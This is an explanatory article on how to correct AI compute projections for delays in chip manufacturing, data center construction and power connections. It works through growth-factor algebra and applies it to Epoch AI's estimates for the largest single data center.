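# Adjusting AI compute projections for hardware and construction delays

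## What compute projections measure and where delays enter

AI companies train and run their models on large numbers of specialized chips, and "compute" means the arithmetic that those chips do or could do. A compute projection is a forecast of the amount of compute at a later date, such as the number of operations in the largest training run of 2028 or the computing capacity running worldwide in 2030. Compute has grown by a roughly steady multiple each year, and most projections assume that it will keep doing so. But this growth depends on chip plants, construction and power connections, which are often late. If a large data center opens a year after its announced date, the forecast could be wrong by a year, by much more, or hardly at all.

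Any of these answers can be right, depending on which quantity the forecast covers and whether the delay happens once or holds up everything after it.

### What the forecasts count

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training one model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Because it is a total, training compute depends on time as well as on hardware:

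training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × length of the run

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that xAI trained its Grok 4 model with around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on a cluster equal to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips had averaged a third of that speed (an assumed figure), the run would have lasted about 88 days. Epoch AI also finds that training runs for the leading language models have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, so some of the growth in training compute required no new buildings.

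Compute stock is the total AI computing capacity that a company, or the world, has running at a given time, measured in operations per second. Since chips differ in speed, analysts usually express this total in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The peak speeds come from specification sheets, and real performance can differ from them.

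Epoch AI's published world total covers chips that customers have received and could install, whether or not anyone has switched them on, so it includes chips sitting in a warehouse. When a building is late, this total does not change, even though fewer chips are running than would have been otherwise.

Single-site capacity is the compute stock of one data center. Forecasters track it because the largest site limits the size of any training run confined to one location. In November 2026 the largest known site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, the successor of xAI. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates its capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Sites of this size open in stages. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI estimated about 130,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, 250,000 in December and 510,000 in May 2026. A claim that such a site is a year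 late is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the first or the last building was late.

If a data center planned to hold 500,000 H100-equivalents opens a year late, a forecast of that site's capacity is off by the full year. A forecast for the largest site in the world may be off by much less, because another site is often nearly as large. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle site and Meta's Prometheus alternated as the largest. The delay has little effect on a forecast of the world's total stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that customers had received roughly 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025, and 500,000 is about 3 percent of that.

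The effect of a construction delay on training compute is hard to estimate because it depends on whether the developer has other chips to use. A developer that planned to train its next model in the delayed building may have chips, owned or rented, that it can move from research or from inference (running finished models for users). If it has none to spare, the training run can't start until the building is ready, and training compute falls behind the forecast by the full length of the delay.

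### Growth factors, doubling times and orders of magnitude

Forecasters express the same growth rate as a growth factor, a doubling time or a number of orders of magnitude per year. The growth factor is the number by which a quantity is multiplied each year. At a growth factor of 4x, 1 unit of compute becomes 4 after one year, 16 after two and 64 after three. Since 4 is 2 × 2, the quantity doubles twice a year, so its doubling time is six months. An order of magnitude is a tenfold increase. At 4x a year, 1 unit becomes 10 in about 20 months, which is about 0.6 orders of magnitude per year. For a growth factor *g*, the doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 / log *g*, and the number of orders of magnitude per year is log₁₀ *g*.

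| Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Total growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 9 months | 0.4 | 16x |
| 4x | 6 months | 0.6 | 64x |
| 5x | 5.2 months | 0.7 | 125x |

Two of these rows correspond to trends that Epoch AI reports. The training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x per year since 2020, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x per year since 2024. Training compute can grow faster than chip sales for a while, partly because training runs have become longer. Frontier developers can also use a larger share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, others use much of the world's capacity, and OpenAI and Anthropic have had the money to expand their compute faster than the world total has grown. Their share cannot grow indefinitely, and once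 a few developers use most of the chips, a shortfall in world supply will affect their training runs much more directly.

People can agree on all the facts about a delay and still disagree about how bad it is, because the same error can be measured in time or in amount. If compute is projected to grow 4x per year, a one-year delay leaves it at a quarter of the forecast amount, so "a year late" and "75 percent below forecast" describe the same error.

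### From chip plant to training run

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators begin in a plant belonging to TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, where machines build circuits layer by layer on a silicon wafer and a saw then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Even when all goes well, manufacturing takes from 12 weeks to more than six months, according to ECIA, a trade association for electronic components. Delays can arise at this stage because the plant has no free capacity and the order has to wait, or because too many dies on each wafer are defective.

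Before a die can be used, TSMC must package it with other parts into a working accelerator. According to the trade outlet I-Connect007, a Blackwell accelerator contains two large compute dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies them with data. Other plants make the memory, so a shortage of either memory or packaging capacity may hold up finished dies. TSMC now produces Blackwell wafers in Arizona, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America*, every die from that plant still crosses the Pacific for packaging, and nobody makes high-bandwidth memory in the United States. A new chip plant therefore adds fewer accelerators than its wafer output suggests if packaging and memory production have not grown with it.

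Server manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then mount the accelerators in racks, together with ordinary processors, networking, power supplies and liquid cooling. One common Nvidia rack holds 72 accelerators and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in a data center that does no AI work. For the newer Vera Rubin racks, Nvidia says more than a million components from 25 factory sites come together in Taiwan. The manufacturers stress-test the finished machines before shipping them. A shortage of one minor part can delay an otherwise complete rack, and so can a leak or a fault that appears under load.

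Data center construction follows a separate schedule, which usually starts well before the chips are made. A data center company needs land and permits, then a structure, outdoor cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. Bad weather, a shortage of electricians or a dispute over an air-quality permit can stop the work. The operator may also wait for a grid connection, put gas turbines on the site, or do first one and then the other, as at Abilene. The chips sit idle until the power arrives. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, describing this situation in late 2025. He said his problem was now a lack of "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and water ready for use, rather than the supply of chips, and that he risked having "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug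 in".

Once the racks, building and power are in place, technicians install and connect the machines and test the whole cluster. When Epoch AI's *Methodology* has to infer which chips a data center contains, it allows one quarter between a chip's sale and its deployment. The training run can start only after the cluster has been tested, and the developer may decide to use the new capacity for paying users instead. The run may take months, and any resulting model appears later still.

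Chips and buildings are supplied separately and combined only at the end, so adjusting a forecast requires knowing which will be ready last. If a site's power arrives in October, the site opens on the same date whether its racks arrived in April or September. The power connection is then the binding constraint, meaning the stage whose delay holds up the whole project while other stages have time to spare. Chips can also be moved. When a building is late, its owner can often send the accelerators to another site that has power, so the company loses less compute than the delayed site does. A delay at a chip plant, however, reduces the total supply of accelerators.

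### Lead time, slip, shift and slowdown

People use "delay" to mean several different things, which a forecaster has to distinguish. For example, a café owner might plan to double her number of cafés every year, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. Each café takes nine months from the signing of the lease to the first customer. Those nine months are the lead time, the planned time from the decision to build or buy something until it is in use. A long lead time does not make a café late, because she can sign the lease earlier.

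One year the builders finish in June instead of March. This is a three-month slip, where a slip is how long after its planned date a project finishes. If every café slips by three months but the owner keeps signing new leases on the dates she originally planned, the chain still doubles every year. It reaches 8, 16 and 1,024 cafés three months late each time. This is a shift, meaning that the growth curve moves later but its growth factor is unchanged.

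Suppose instead that she needs the income from each round of cafés before she can start the next. The same three-month slip now holds up every later round. Each doubling takes 15 months instead of 12, and the growth factor falls from 2x to about 1.74x a year. After five years she has 16 cafés instead of the planned 32, which puts her a year behind. After ten years she is two years behind. This is a slowdown, meaning a lasting fall in the growth factor, and the gap from the old trend keeps widening.

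The delay at each café is the same in both stories, so a record of late openings isn't enough to tell whether a trend has shifted or slowed. We also need to know whether later projects wait for earlier ones. In AI they do to some extent, for instance when a developer needs revenue from its present models to pay for the next data center, or when a late site ties up a construction crew. But companies also start many sites at once and order chips years ahead, like the owner who keeps signing leases.

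Projects can also finish early. xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days after hearing that the job would take two years, and Epoch AI warns that data center schedules "can slow down or speed up". But the errors do not cancel out, because planners in most fields underestimate how long projects will take far more often than they overestimate it.

### The planning fallacy

People underestimate how long a project will take even when they have seen similar projects run late, a tendency Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named the "planning fallacy" in *Intuitive Prediction*. In their example, a building will be finished on time only if no delivery is late, no strike occurs, the weather stays normal, and so on. Each mishap is unlikely, but with ten independent ones at 5 percent each, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one occurs. Planners miss this because they think through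 the steps of their own project and do not ask how long such projects usually take. Kahneman and Tversky argue that adding some months for safety seldom solves the problem, since the new date stays too close to the old one.

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) compared predicted and actual completion times for psychology students who were finishing a thesis. On average the students expected to need 33.9 more days and took 55.5. Fewer than half finished by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible. Still, students who predicted later dates generally finished later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. For large public works, the paper also mentions a second possible cause of overly early dates, which is that promoters may quote them on purpose to win approval.

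## Choosing the projection to adjust

Planners' dates tend to be too early, but a compute forecast contains that error only if it relies on them. Some forecasts extend a past trend, which already reflects any delays during that period. Others add up the announced expansions of chip plants and power companies, whose dates are fully subject to the planning fallacy. To correct a forecast for delay, we need to know which quantity it covers and where its numbers came from.

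### Series that grow at different rates

"AI compute grows fourfold a year" could refer to several quantities, most of which grow at a different rate. The growth factors below come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), its *AI scaling* and its November 2026 dashboard.

| Quantity | Growth factor per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5x | since 2020 |
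| OpenAI's compute stock | about 4x | 2024 and 2025 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4x | since 2023 |
| OpenAI's data center power | about 3x | 2024 and 2025 |
| World compute stock | about 3x | 2025 |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | since 2024 |

Because growth compounds, a rate of 5x a year multiplies compute by 625 between 2026 and 2030, while 2.5x a year multiplies it by 39. A forecaster who mistakes one series for another can therefore make a far larger error than a construction delay would cause.

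The two rows on OpenAI's data centers describe the same machines. Their power tripled each year while their computing capacity roughly quadrupled, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. If a one-gigawatt site is late, the missing compute therefore depends on which generation of chips it would have held. Delays also affect chip sales differently from the stock of compute. If every plant stopped shipping for three months, quarterly sales would fall to zero, but the world's stock would only stop growing.

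### The factors behind a training run

The formula for training compute begins with the number of chips in the run. A forecaster who starts from world supply has to break that number down further:

chips in the run = world stock × developer's share of it × fraction of that share given to the run

When the world stock is in H100-equivalents, the count already allows for differences in chip speed. Speed per chip is then simply that of one H100. With "utilization" for the share of peak speed achieved, the whole formula becomes:

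training compute = world stock × developer's share × fraction given to the run × speed of one H100 × utilization × duration

Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used about 1.7 million of them, or 11 percent. If OpenAI gave a tenth of its chips to one run for 90 days, and they operated at a third of their peak speed, the run would use about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The share of chips, the length of the run and the fraction of peak speed are assumptions, and developers seldom publish any of them.

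Growth factors multiply as the quantities do. If the world stock grows 2.5x a year and a developer's share grows 1.5x, the developer's stock grows 3.75x. A late data center reduces the running stock and may also reduce one developer's share. It doesn't directly affect utilization or training duration, although a developer can respond to a shortage by training for longer.

This matters because some of the other factors will stop growing even if every building opens on time. One is the length of training runs. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and it expects the leading developers to reach that length around 2027. If longer runs contribute a factor of 1.4x to 5x growth, growth will fall to about 3.6x when runs stop getting longer, unless developers add chips faster to compensate. A forecaster who saw this fall in 2028 could easily mistake it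 for the effect of construction delays.

The developer's share of the world's compute may also reach its limit within a few years. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their stock every year while the world's stock triples. They would hold 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five.

### Projections that extend a trend

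*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) projects that the largest training cluster will grow tenfold every two years, or about 3.2x a year. The cluster would need 1 gigawatt (GW) of power and cost tens of billions of dollars in 2026, 10 GW and hundreds of billions in 2028, and 100 GW and more than a trillion dollars in 2030. The 10 GW cluster would use about as much electricity in a year as Washington state, and the 100 GW cluster about a fifth of what the United States generates (*IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*).

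Aschenbrenner extrapolated the trend to get the steps in his projection. As evidence that companies were keeping to the trend, he cited purchases and rumored plans, including one by Microsoft and OpenAI for a $100 billion cluster in 2028. He made no separate deduction for late projects. He also expected that if chips became unexpectedly efficient, companies would use the same amount of power and get more compute from it. A late power supply would therefore directly affect every step of his projection.

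Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, also extends trends, but its main subject is training compute. Epoch AI found that training compute had grown 4x to 5x a year since 2010 and expected the largest models of 2030 to use 1,000 times as much as the largest of 2025, which is about 4x a year. It assumed that recent growth would continue unless there was an obvious reason it should not. It listed shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a departure from the trend, so it treated delay as a risk to the forecast but did not lower the forecast in advance.

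The same report projects that the world's installed capacity will grow only 2.3x a year. Epoch AI explains that training compute can grow faster than this because one frontier run used only about 2.5 percent of installed capacity. If run length and utilization stay the same, training growth of 4x a year would raise that share to about 40 percent after five years, and growth of 5x would raise it to about 120 percent, which is impossible. Longer runs would lower the share, but the upper end of the report's range still leaves little slack for late construction by 2030, while the lower end leaves a good deal.

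### Projections built up from supply

In 2024 Epoch AI published a study of whether training compute could keep growing about 4x a year until 2030. That pace leads to a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, and the study's conclusion is that such a run would probably be feasible. This is a weaker claim than a forecast that somebody will carry it out. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

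| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency here means the minimum time each training step takes. A larger model needs more steps in sequence, and past a certain point extra chips no longer shorten the run. Neither latency nor the supply of data depends on construction, so delays affect only power and chips. Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second.

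The estimate for power across many sites shows where delays enter the projection. Epoch AI started with about 40 GW of US data center capacity and assumed it would grow 15 percent a year, to 90 GW in 2030. Ordinary computing would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of the AI capacity and give 80 percent of its share, or about 8 GW, to a single run. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 GW.

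The growth rate of 15 percent comes partly from forecasts by utilities and banks. Epoch AI noted that data center plans for 2024 and 2025 implied 32 percent growth "if completed on time", so its central estimate is well below the growth that builders planned. But the margin of 2 GW is small. If all US data centers opened a year late, total capacity in 2030 would be about 78 GW. If ordinary computing still took 60 GW, AI would have 18 GW instead of 30, and the largest run would have less than 5 GW. The delay would cut total capacity by 13 percent but AI's capacity by 40 percent, because AI gets what remains after other uses. Epoch AI also noted that cloud companies could move capacity from other uses to AI, which would reduce the loss.

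The chip estimate assumes that manufacturers' planned expansions happen on schedule. Its range is wide, however, from 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents available for training.

*Compute Forecast* (Romeo Dean, 2025), which supports *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, covers chip supply in more detail. Dean projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. The leading company's share would grow 1.5x a year, from about 5 percent to as much as 20 percent. The leader's compute would therefore grow 3.4x a year, making it about 40 times as large in December 2027 as three years before. Dean used 1.4x for the share when he calculated individual training runs, which would make the three-year increase about 31 times, so anyone adjusting the forecast should state which figure they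 started with.

The leader's training runs grow more slowly than its compute stock. Dean expected training's share of that compute to fall from 40 percent to 20 percent during 2027, as experiments and other research took more. He called this forecast a best guess and the supply estimates uncertain but informed.

Growth of 2.25x in the world stock combines chips that improve 1.35x a year with chip production that grows 1.65x. Dean expected advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit production. TSMC had announced plans to expand packaging 1.6x a year, but he expected it to reach 2x. He then divided by 1.2 to account for manufacturing difficulties, such as lower yields and the time lost when production lines switch to new designs. The result, about 1.65x, is close to TSMC's plan because the two adjustments almost cancel.

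Dean estimated that the chips would need about 60 GW of power worldwide by the end of 2027, but he did not reduce the number of chips to allow for delays in power or buildings. His world stock is roughly the running total of chips produced, whether or not they have a building to go into.

### How a discount can be counted twice

Dean's forecast already includes a deduction for poor packaging yields. A forecaster who divides its production growth by another 1.2 to account for them would count them twice, and doing this every year for three years would make annual chip production 42 percent too low. Deducting for late grid connections would be legitimate, because the forecast doesn't allow for them.

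Double counting is harder to notice when the data already include past delays. A trend in training compute is based on finished models and the dates when developers finished them. If data centers opened six months late throughout the period, the trend already includes that delay. It needs no correction if future data centers also open six months late, and a three-month correction if they open nine months late. The projections by Aschenbrenner and in *AI in 2030* therefore need a correction only for delays worse than those of the past, even though neither contains an explicit allowance for delays. A forecast based on announced opening dates needs a correction for the entire nine-month delay.

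Estimates of the current stock may also already include a delay. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated that 16 million were in operation, assuming one quarter between sale and use. A lag of two quarters would give about 12 million. Subtracting another quarter's delay from the 16 million would therefore give a figure 25% too low, if Epoch AI's assumption is right. Some companies may install chips in less than a quarter. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

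Forecasters can make similar mistakes with lead times and cautious ranges. The 2024 study allowed three to five years as the planned time for building new power stations, so only time beyond that counts as delay. The low end of its power range for a distributed run, 2 GW, already reflects slow growth. A forecaster who starts there and then subtracts a year for slow construction makes much of the same deduction twice.

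### Whether fourfold growth is the right baseline

Epoch AI's summary of findings gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 4x to 6x around its 5x trend. A forecast that uses 4x growth is therefore at the slow end of that range and may look cautious even before any correction for delay.

The recent part of the trend is poorly measured, though. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has had little data on closed models since early 2025, and the largest run it knows of is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On a path that grows 4x a year and reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, the largest run of 2026 would use about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

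In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. These included some models that had advanced the frontier of capabilities. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. His colleague Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their data.

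A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need only a small share of Anthropic's chips. At a third of peak speed, about 19,000 H100-equivalents could complete it in 90 days. Anthropic probably had more than a million at the end of 2025, so the run would occupy less than 2 percent of them, or about 4 percent if the chips used 16-bit arithmetic, which is half as fast. One late building is therefore unlikely to have delayed a run of that size. A shortage would be more likely to affect such models indirectly, by leaving less compute for the experiments that produce better algorithms.

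Kaplan's figures do not refute the 5x trend, because Epoch AI tracks the largest runs of any developer, while Kaplan was describing most of one company's models. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, made the related point that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute, since Kaplan said only "most."

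But the figures weaken confidence in outside estimates, including Nesov's own. He had estimated that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but he now infers that several of the models took fewer than 10²⁶, which would make his estimate at least three times too high. He also cut his guess for Anthropic's next large run from 6 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁷, partly because he now thinks the company trains in 16-bit arithmetic, in which the same chips perform fewer operations.

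An error of that size would change the estimated trend. Growth of 5x a year for five years multiplies compute by 3,125. If the estimate for the last year was three times too high and the estimate for the first year was correct, the true multiple is about 1,040, or 4x a year. Nobody has shown that Epoch AI's estimates for the largest runs are wrong by this much. Still, 4x seems a better central assumption than 5x for the years to 2030, because of the doubt about these estimates and the approaching limit on run length.

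The starting level needs as much care as the growth factor. If compute grows 4x a year, a baseline three times too high makes the projection reach every later level about nine and a half months too early, an error that analysts could easily mistake for a construction delay. The compute stock is safer to adjust than training compute because analysts can check it against chip sales and companies' reported power capacity. To estimate training compute, a forecaster can first correct the stock for delay, then apply explicit assumptions about the developer's share, the fraction of that share used for one training run, utilization and the run's duration.

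## Calculating the effect of a delay on an exponential trend

Once a forecaster has chosen a baseline and knows which delays it already includes, they can calculate the effect of any further delay with a few lines of algebra.

### A one-time delay

Suppose compute starts at *C* and grows by a factor *g* each year, so that after *t* years it is *C* × *g*ᵗ. If everything then happens *d* years late, compute at time *t* is only what the trend would have given *d* years earlier:

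delayed compute = *C* × *g*ᵗ⁻ᵈ = trend ÷ *g*ᵈ

Delaying an exponential trend by *d* years divides compute on every later date by *g*ᵈ, where *g* is the annual growth factor. The same delay therefore causes a larger proportional loss when growth is faster. A six-month delay leaves 63 percent of the originally projected compute if the trend is 2.5x a year, 50 percent at 4x, and 45 percent at 5x.

Reaching *M* times the starting level takes ln *M* / ln *g* years on the original trend, where ln is the natural logarithm. Shifting the trend by *d* years delays that milestone by *d* years, however large *M* is.

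The same equation also works backwards, which is how to convert a measured shortfall into time:

years behind = ln(trend ÷ actual) / ln *g*

If compute is 30 percent below a 4x trend, it is about three months behind.

In practice, only some projects are late. If a share *f* of the planned capacity arrives *d* years late and the rest arrives on time, compute is the planned amount multiplied by (1 − *f*) + *f*/*g*ᵈ. With annual growth of 4x (*g* = 4) and half the capacity a year late, 62.5 percent of the planned compute is running. The total is then about four months behind, although the average delay is six months, so shifting the whole curve by the average delay subtracts too much compute.

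### A lasting fall in the growth factor

In a slowdown, growth falls from *g* to a lower factor *h* and stays there. A level *M* times the one at which the slowdown began now takes ln *M* / ln *h* years to reach, so it arrives late by

delay = ln *M* × (1/ln *h* − 1/ln *g*)

This delay grows with *M*. If growth falls from 4x to 3x a year, a tenfold increase arrives about five months late, a hundredfold increase ten months late and a thousandfold increase almost 16 months late. After *t* years, compute is below the trend by a factor of (*g*/*h*)ᵗ, which in this example is 1.3 after one year and 4.2 after five.

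A forecaster can look for this pattern by calculating the lag at several dates. The lag stays constant in a pure shift, but in a slowdown it grows each year by 1 − ln *h*/ln *g* years, or about two and a half months if annual growth falls from 4x to 3x.

### A slip at every tenfold step

In the third case, which falls between the other two, each tenfold increase in compute brings a new delay of *s* years, perhaps because sites ten times larger need a kind of substation that nobody has built before. At 4x a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months without delays. If each increase can't begin until the previous one is finished, the delays add up, so the first increase arrives *s* years late, the second 2*s* and the third 3*s*.

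Since every step now takes *s* years longer, growth has slowed. The new growth factor is

*h* = 10^(1/(*T* + *s*))

where *T* is the number of years a tenfold increase used to take. A slip of three months per step reduces 4x growth to 3.3x, a slip of six months reduces it to 2.9x, and a slip of a year reduces it to 2.4x. Putting *M* = 10 and this *h* into the slowdown formula gives a delay of exactly *s*, so the two descriptions are equivalent. Epoch AI has proposed a rule of this kind, in which lead times lengthen as projects grow.

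As with the cafés, this holds only if each step waits for the last. Otherwise the result is a shift.

### How two different futures can look the same

If compute grows 4x a year from the end of 2026, it reaches 256 times its starting level by the end of 2030. If growth instead slows to 2x a year in 2029 and 2030, those two years produce the same increase as one year at 4x. Compute at the end of 2030 is then 64 times its starting level, exactly one year behind the original trend.

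Later growth depends on what caused the slowdown. If a temporary shortage held up construction and then ended, growth returns to 4x and the net effect is a one-year delay. If the constraint is permanent, growth stays at 2x.

| End of year | 4x trend | One-year shift | Permanent fall to 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 2029 | 64 | 32 | 32 |
| 2030 | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| 2031 | 1,024 | 256 | 128 |
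| 2032 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| 2034 | 65,536 | 16,384 | 1,024 |

The two paths are identical until the end of 2030, so nobody could tell them apart from compute data up to then. By the end of 2034 they differ by a factor of 16. The shifted path is still one year behind the trend, while the slower one is three years behind.

At the end of 2031, after the first year of different growth, the paths differ by only a factor of two. Outside estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of three, as Nesov's revision of his Claude estimates suggests, so a forecaster who follows training compute might have to wait until the end of 2032 or later to tell clearly which path growth is following.

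In this example, however, the distinction does not affect a forecast that ends in 2030. It matters for longer forecasts, where the reasons for the delay are better evidence than the curve.

### The record for the largest data center

The capacity of the largest single data center is a good series for practicing these calculations because Epoch AI estimates dates for both past and planned sites. In June 2026, Epoch AI researcher Ben Cottier published an analysis of how this record had grown since August 2024, when the Colossus 1 site in Memphis opened. He fitted a line to the logarithms of ten successive records and found growth of 3.3x a year, or a doubling every seven months.

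There are only ten data points, and each is an estimate. For the record-holding sites, Cottier expected the true capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 of his figure 80 percent of the time, and the true opening date to be within three months. He reran the analysis 1,000 times with random errors added to the data. The middle 90 percent of the resulting growth rates ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year.

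Cottier found no site that would be much larger than Colossus 2 (1.1 million H100-equivalents) before the second half of 2027. He expected a return toward the trend at that point, when two very large sites would open, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana.

The trend line reaches 3.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of September 2027. If the record were still 1.1 million, it would lag the trend by ln(3.9/1.1) / ln 3.3 years, or about 13 months. On 1 January 2028 the line reaches 5.2 million, and Hyperion was due to have 3.7 million, a lag of between three and four months. On these figures, the frontier's lag would shrink by more than nine months in about three months.

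This recovery is sudden because the record rises in steps. While it stands still, it falls another month behind the trend line every month, and one large opening can then remove most of the lag in a day. The line runs through the dates on which sites set new records, so the record is usually behind the line just before the next one. In February 2025, shortly before Colossus 1 doubled in size, the record was about five months behind, and nobody would now describe that as a slowdown. A lag of 13 months would be far outside this normal variation, but a lag of three or four months would not.

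### Recalculating with newer data

The expected plateau has since become much shorter. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a page of estimates for that site, included a third building that should raise the site's capacity to 1.82 million H100-equivalents in February 2027. The June analysis had not counted this expansion. By late November, Epoch AI estimated that the site had already reached 1.475 million, slightly more than the 1.4 million it had predicted a year earlier for 2026.

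Globaia (2026), a data visualization organization, has a copy of Epoch AI's dataset from 4 September that contains higher estimates for several later sites. Goodnight, a Texas site that Epoch AI tentatively links to Google, should have 2.28 million H100-equivalents in October 2027. Cedar Rapids should follow with 3.67 million in November and Hyperion with 4.25 million in January 2028.

The table compares both versions with the June trend line. Capacities are in millions of H100-equivalents.

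| Date | Trend | Record in June data | Months behind | Record in newer data | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2026 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 3 | 1.475 | 0 |
| 25 February 2027 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 5 | 1.82 | less than 1 |
| 30 September 2027 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 13 | 1.82 | 8 |
| 1 January 2028 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 3 to 4 | 4.25 | 2 |

The record was therefore on the trend at the end of November 2026. Adding Colossus 2's June and November capacities to the past records raises the fitted growth factor only slightly, to about 3.4x, and lengthens the lags expected for September 2027 and January 2028 by about a month.

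Forecasters who disagree about growth can roughly agree on how many months late the frontier is, but they will differ more on how much compute is missing. Suppose that the trend passes through the November capacity of 1.475 million. Ten months later, with the record at 1.82 million, the lag would be about seven months at 2.3x growth and eight and a half months at 5.1x. The trend would be 1.6 times the record at the lower growth rate and 3.1 times the record at the higher one.

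Analysts who choose different baselines will reach different estimates of the delay. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, found that the performance of leading systems grew 2.5x a year. Growth at that rate from the 100,000 H100-equivalents of September 2024 would give about 1.7 million at the end of September 2027, so a record of 1.82 million would be slightly ahead of schedule. Against this baseline, the sites of 2025 and 2026 arrived unusually early, and the plateau of 2027 brings the record back toward the trend.

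### How secure the recovery is

The return toward the trend depends on dates that are still a year or more away. Epoch AI took the date for Cedar Rapids from a local news report of what the developer expected in July 2025, and the date for Hyperion from a Meta blog post. Cottier thought future sites were more likely to be late than early. If every site due after the Colossus 2 expansion slipped by six months, the record would stay at 1.82 million until April 2028, when it would be almost 14 months behind the trend. That lag is slightly longer than the largest in the June data, although the plateau would be about two months shorter.

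Some of this has already happened at Goodnight. In the June data, its first two buildings were due in June and August 2026. In the September data, both are due six months later, in December 2026 and February 2027, but the completion date for the whole site is still October 2027. The developer may be able to make up the time by working on all six buildings at once, but the October date is less certain than it was.

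The recovery also requires new chips. Epoch AI assumes that Hyperion will contain about 480,000 of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, each worth 8.8 H100-equivalents, while each B300 accelerator at Colossus 2 is worth about 2.5. Hyperion would have more than twice Colossus 2's computing capacity per megawatt. If Rubin were late and Meta used chips like those at Colossus 2, the same building would hold about 2 million H100-equivalents. In January 2028 the record would be nearly ten months behind the trend instead of two, even though construction had finished on time.

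In the newer data, the lag increases again after January 2028. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would set a record of 4.53 million in May, about six months behind the trend, and OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico would reach 5.1 million at the end of the year, about twelve months behind. These lags of two, six and twelve months may reflect missing sites rather than a slowdown, because a list of known sites becomes less complete the further ahead it goes, as the third building at Colossus 2 showed within two months. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites can go from empty land to operation in less than two years, so a company could still start one in early 2027 and open it before the end of 2028.

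These calculations do not directly forecast training compute. Cottier notes that the largest data center may not run as a single training cluster, and that a developer can connect several sites. Other data centers can also catch up while the size of the largest one is unchanged. OpenAI's site in Abilene had passed 1 million H100-equivalents by late November 2026.

### The record for power capacity

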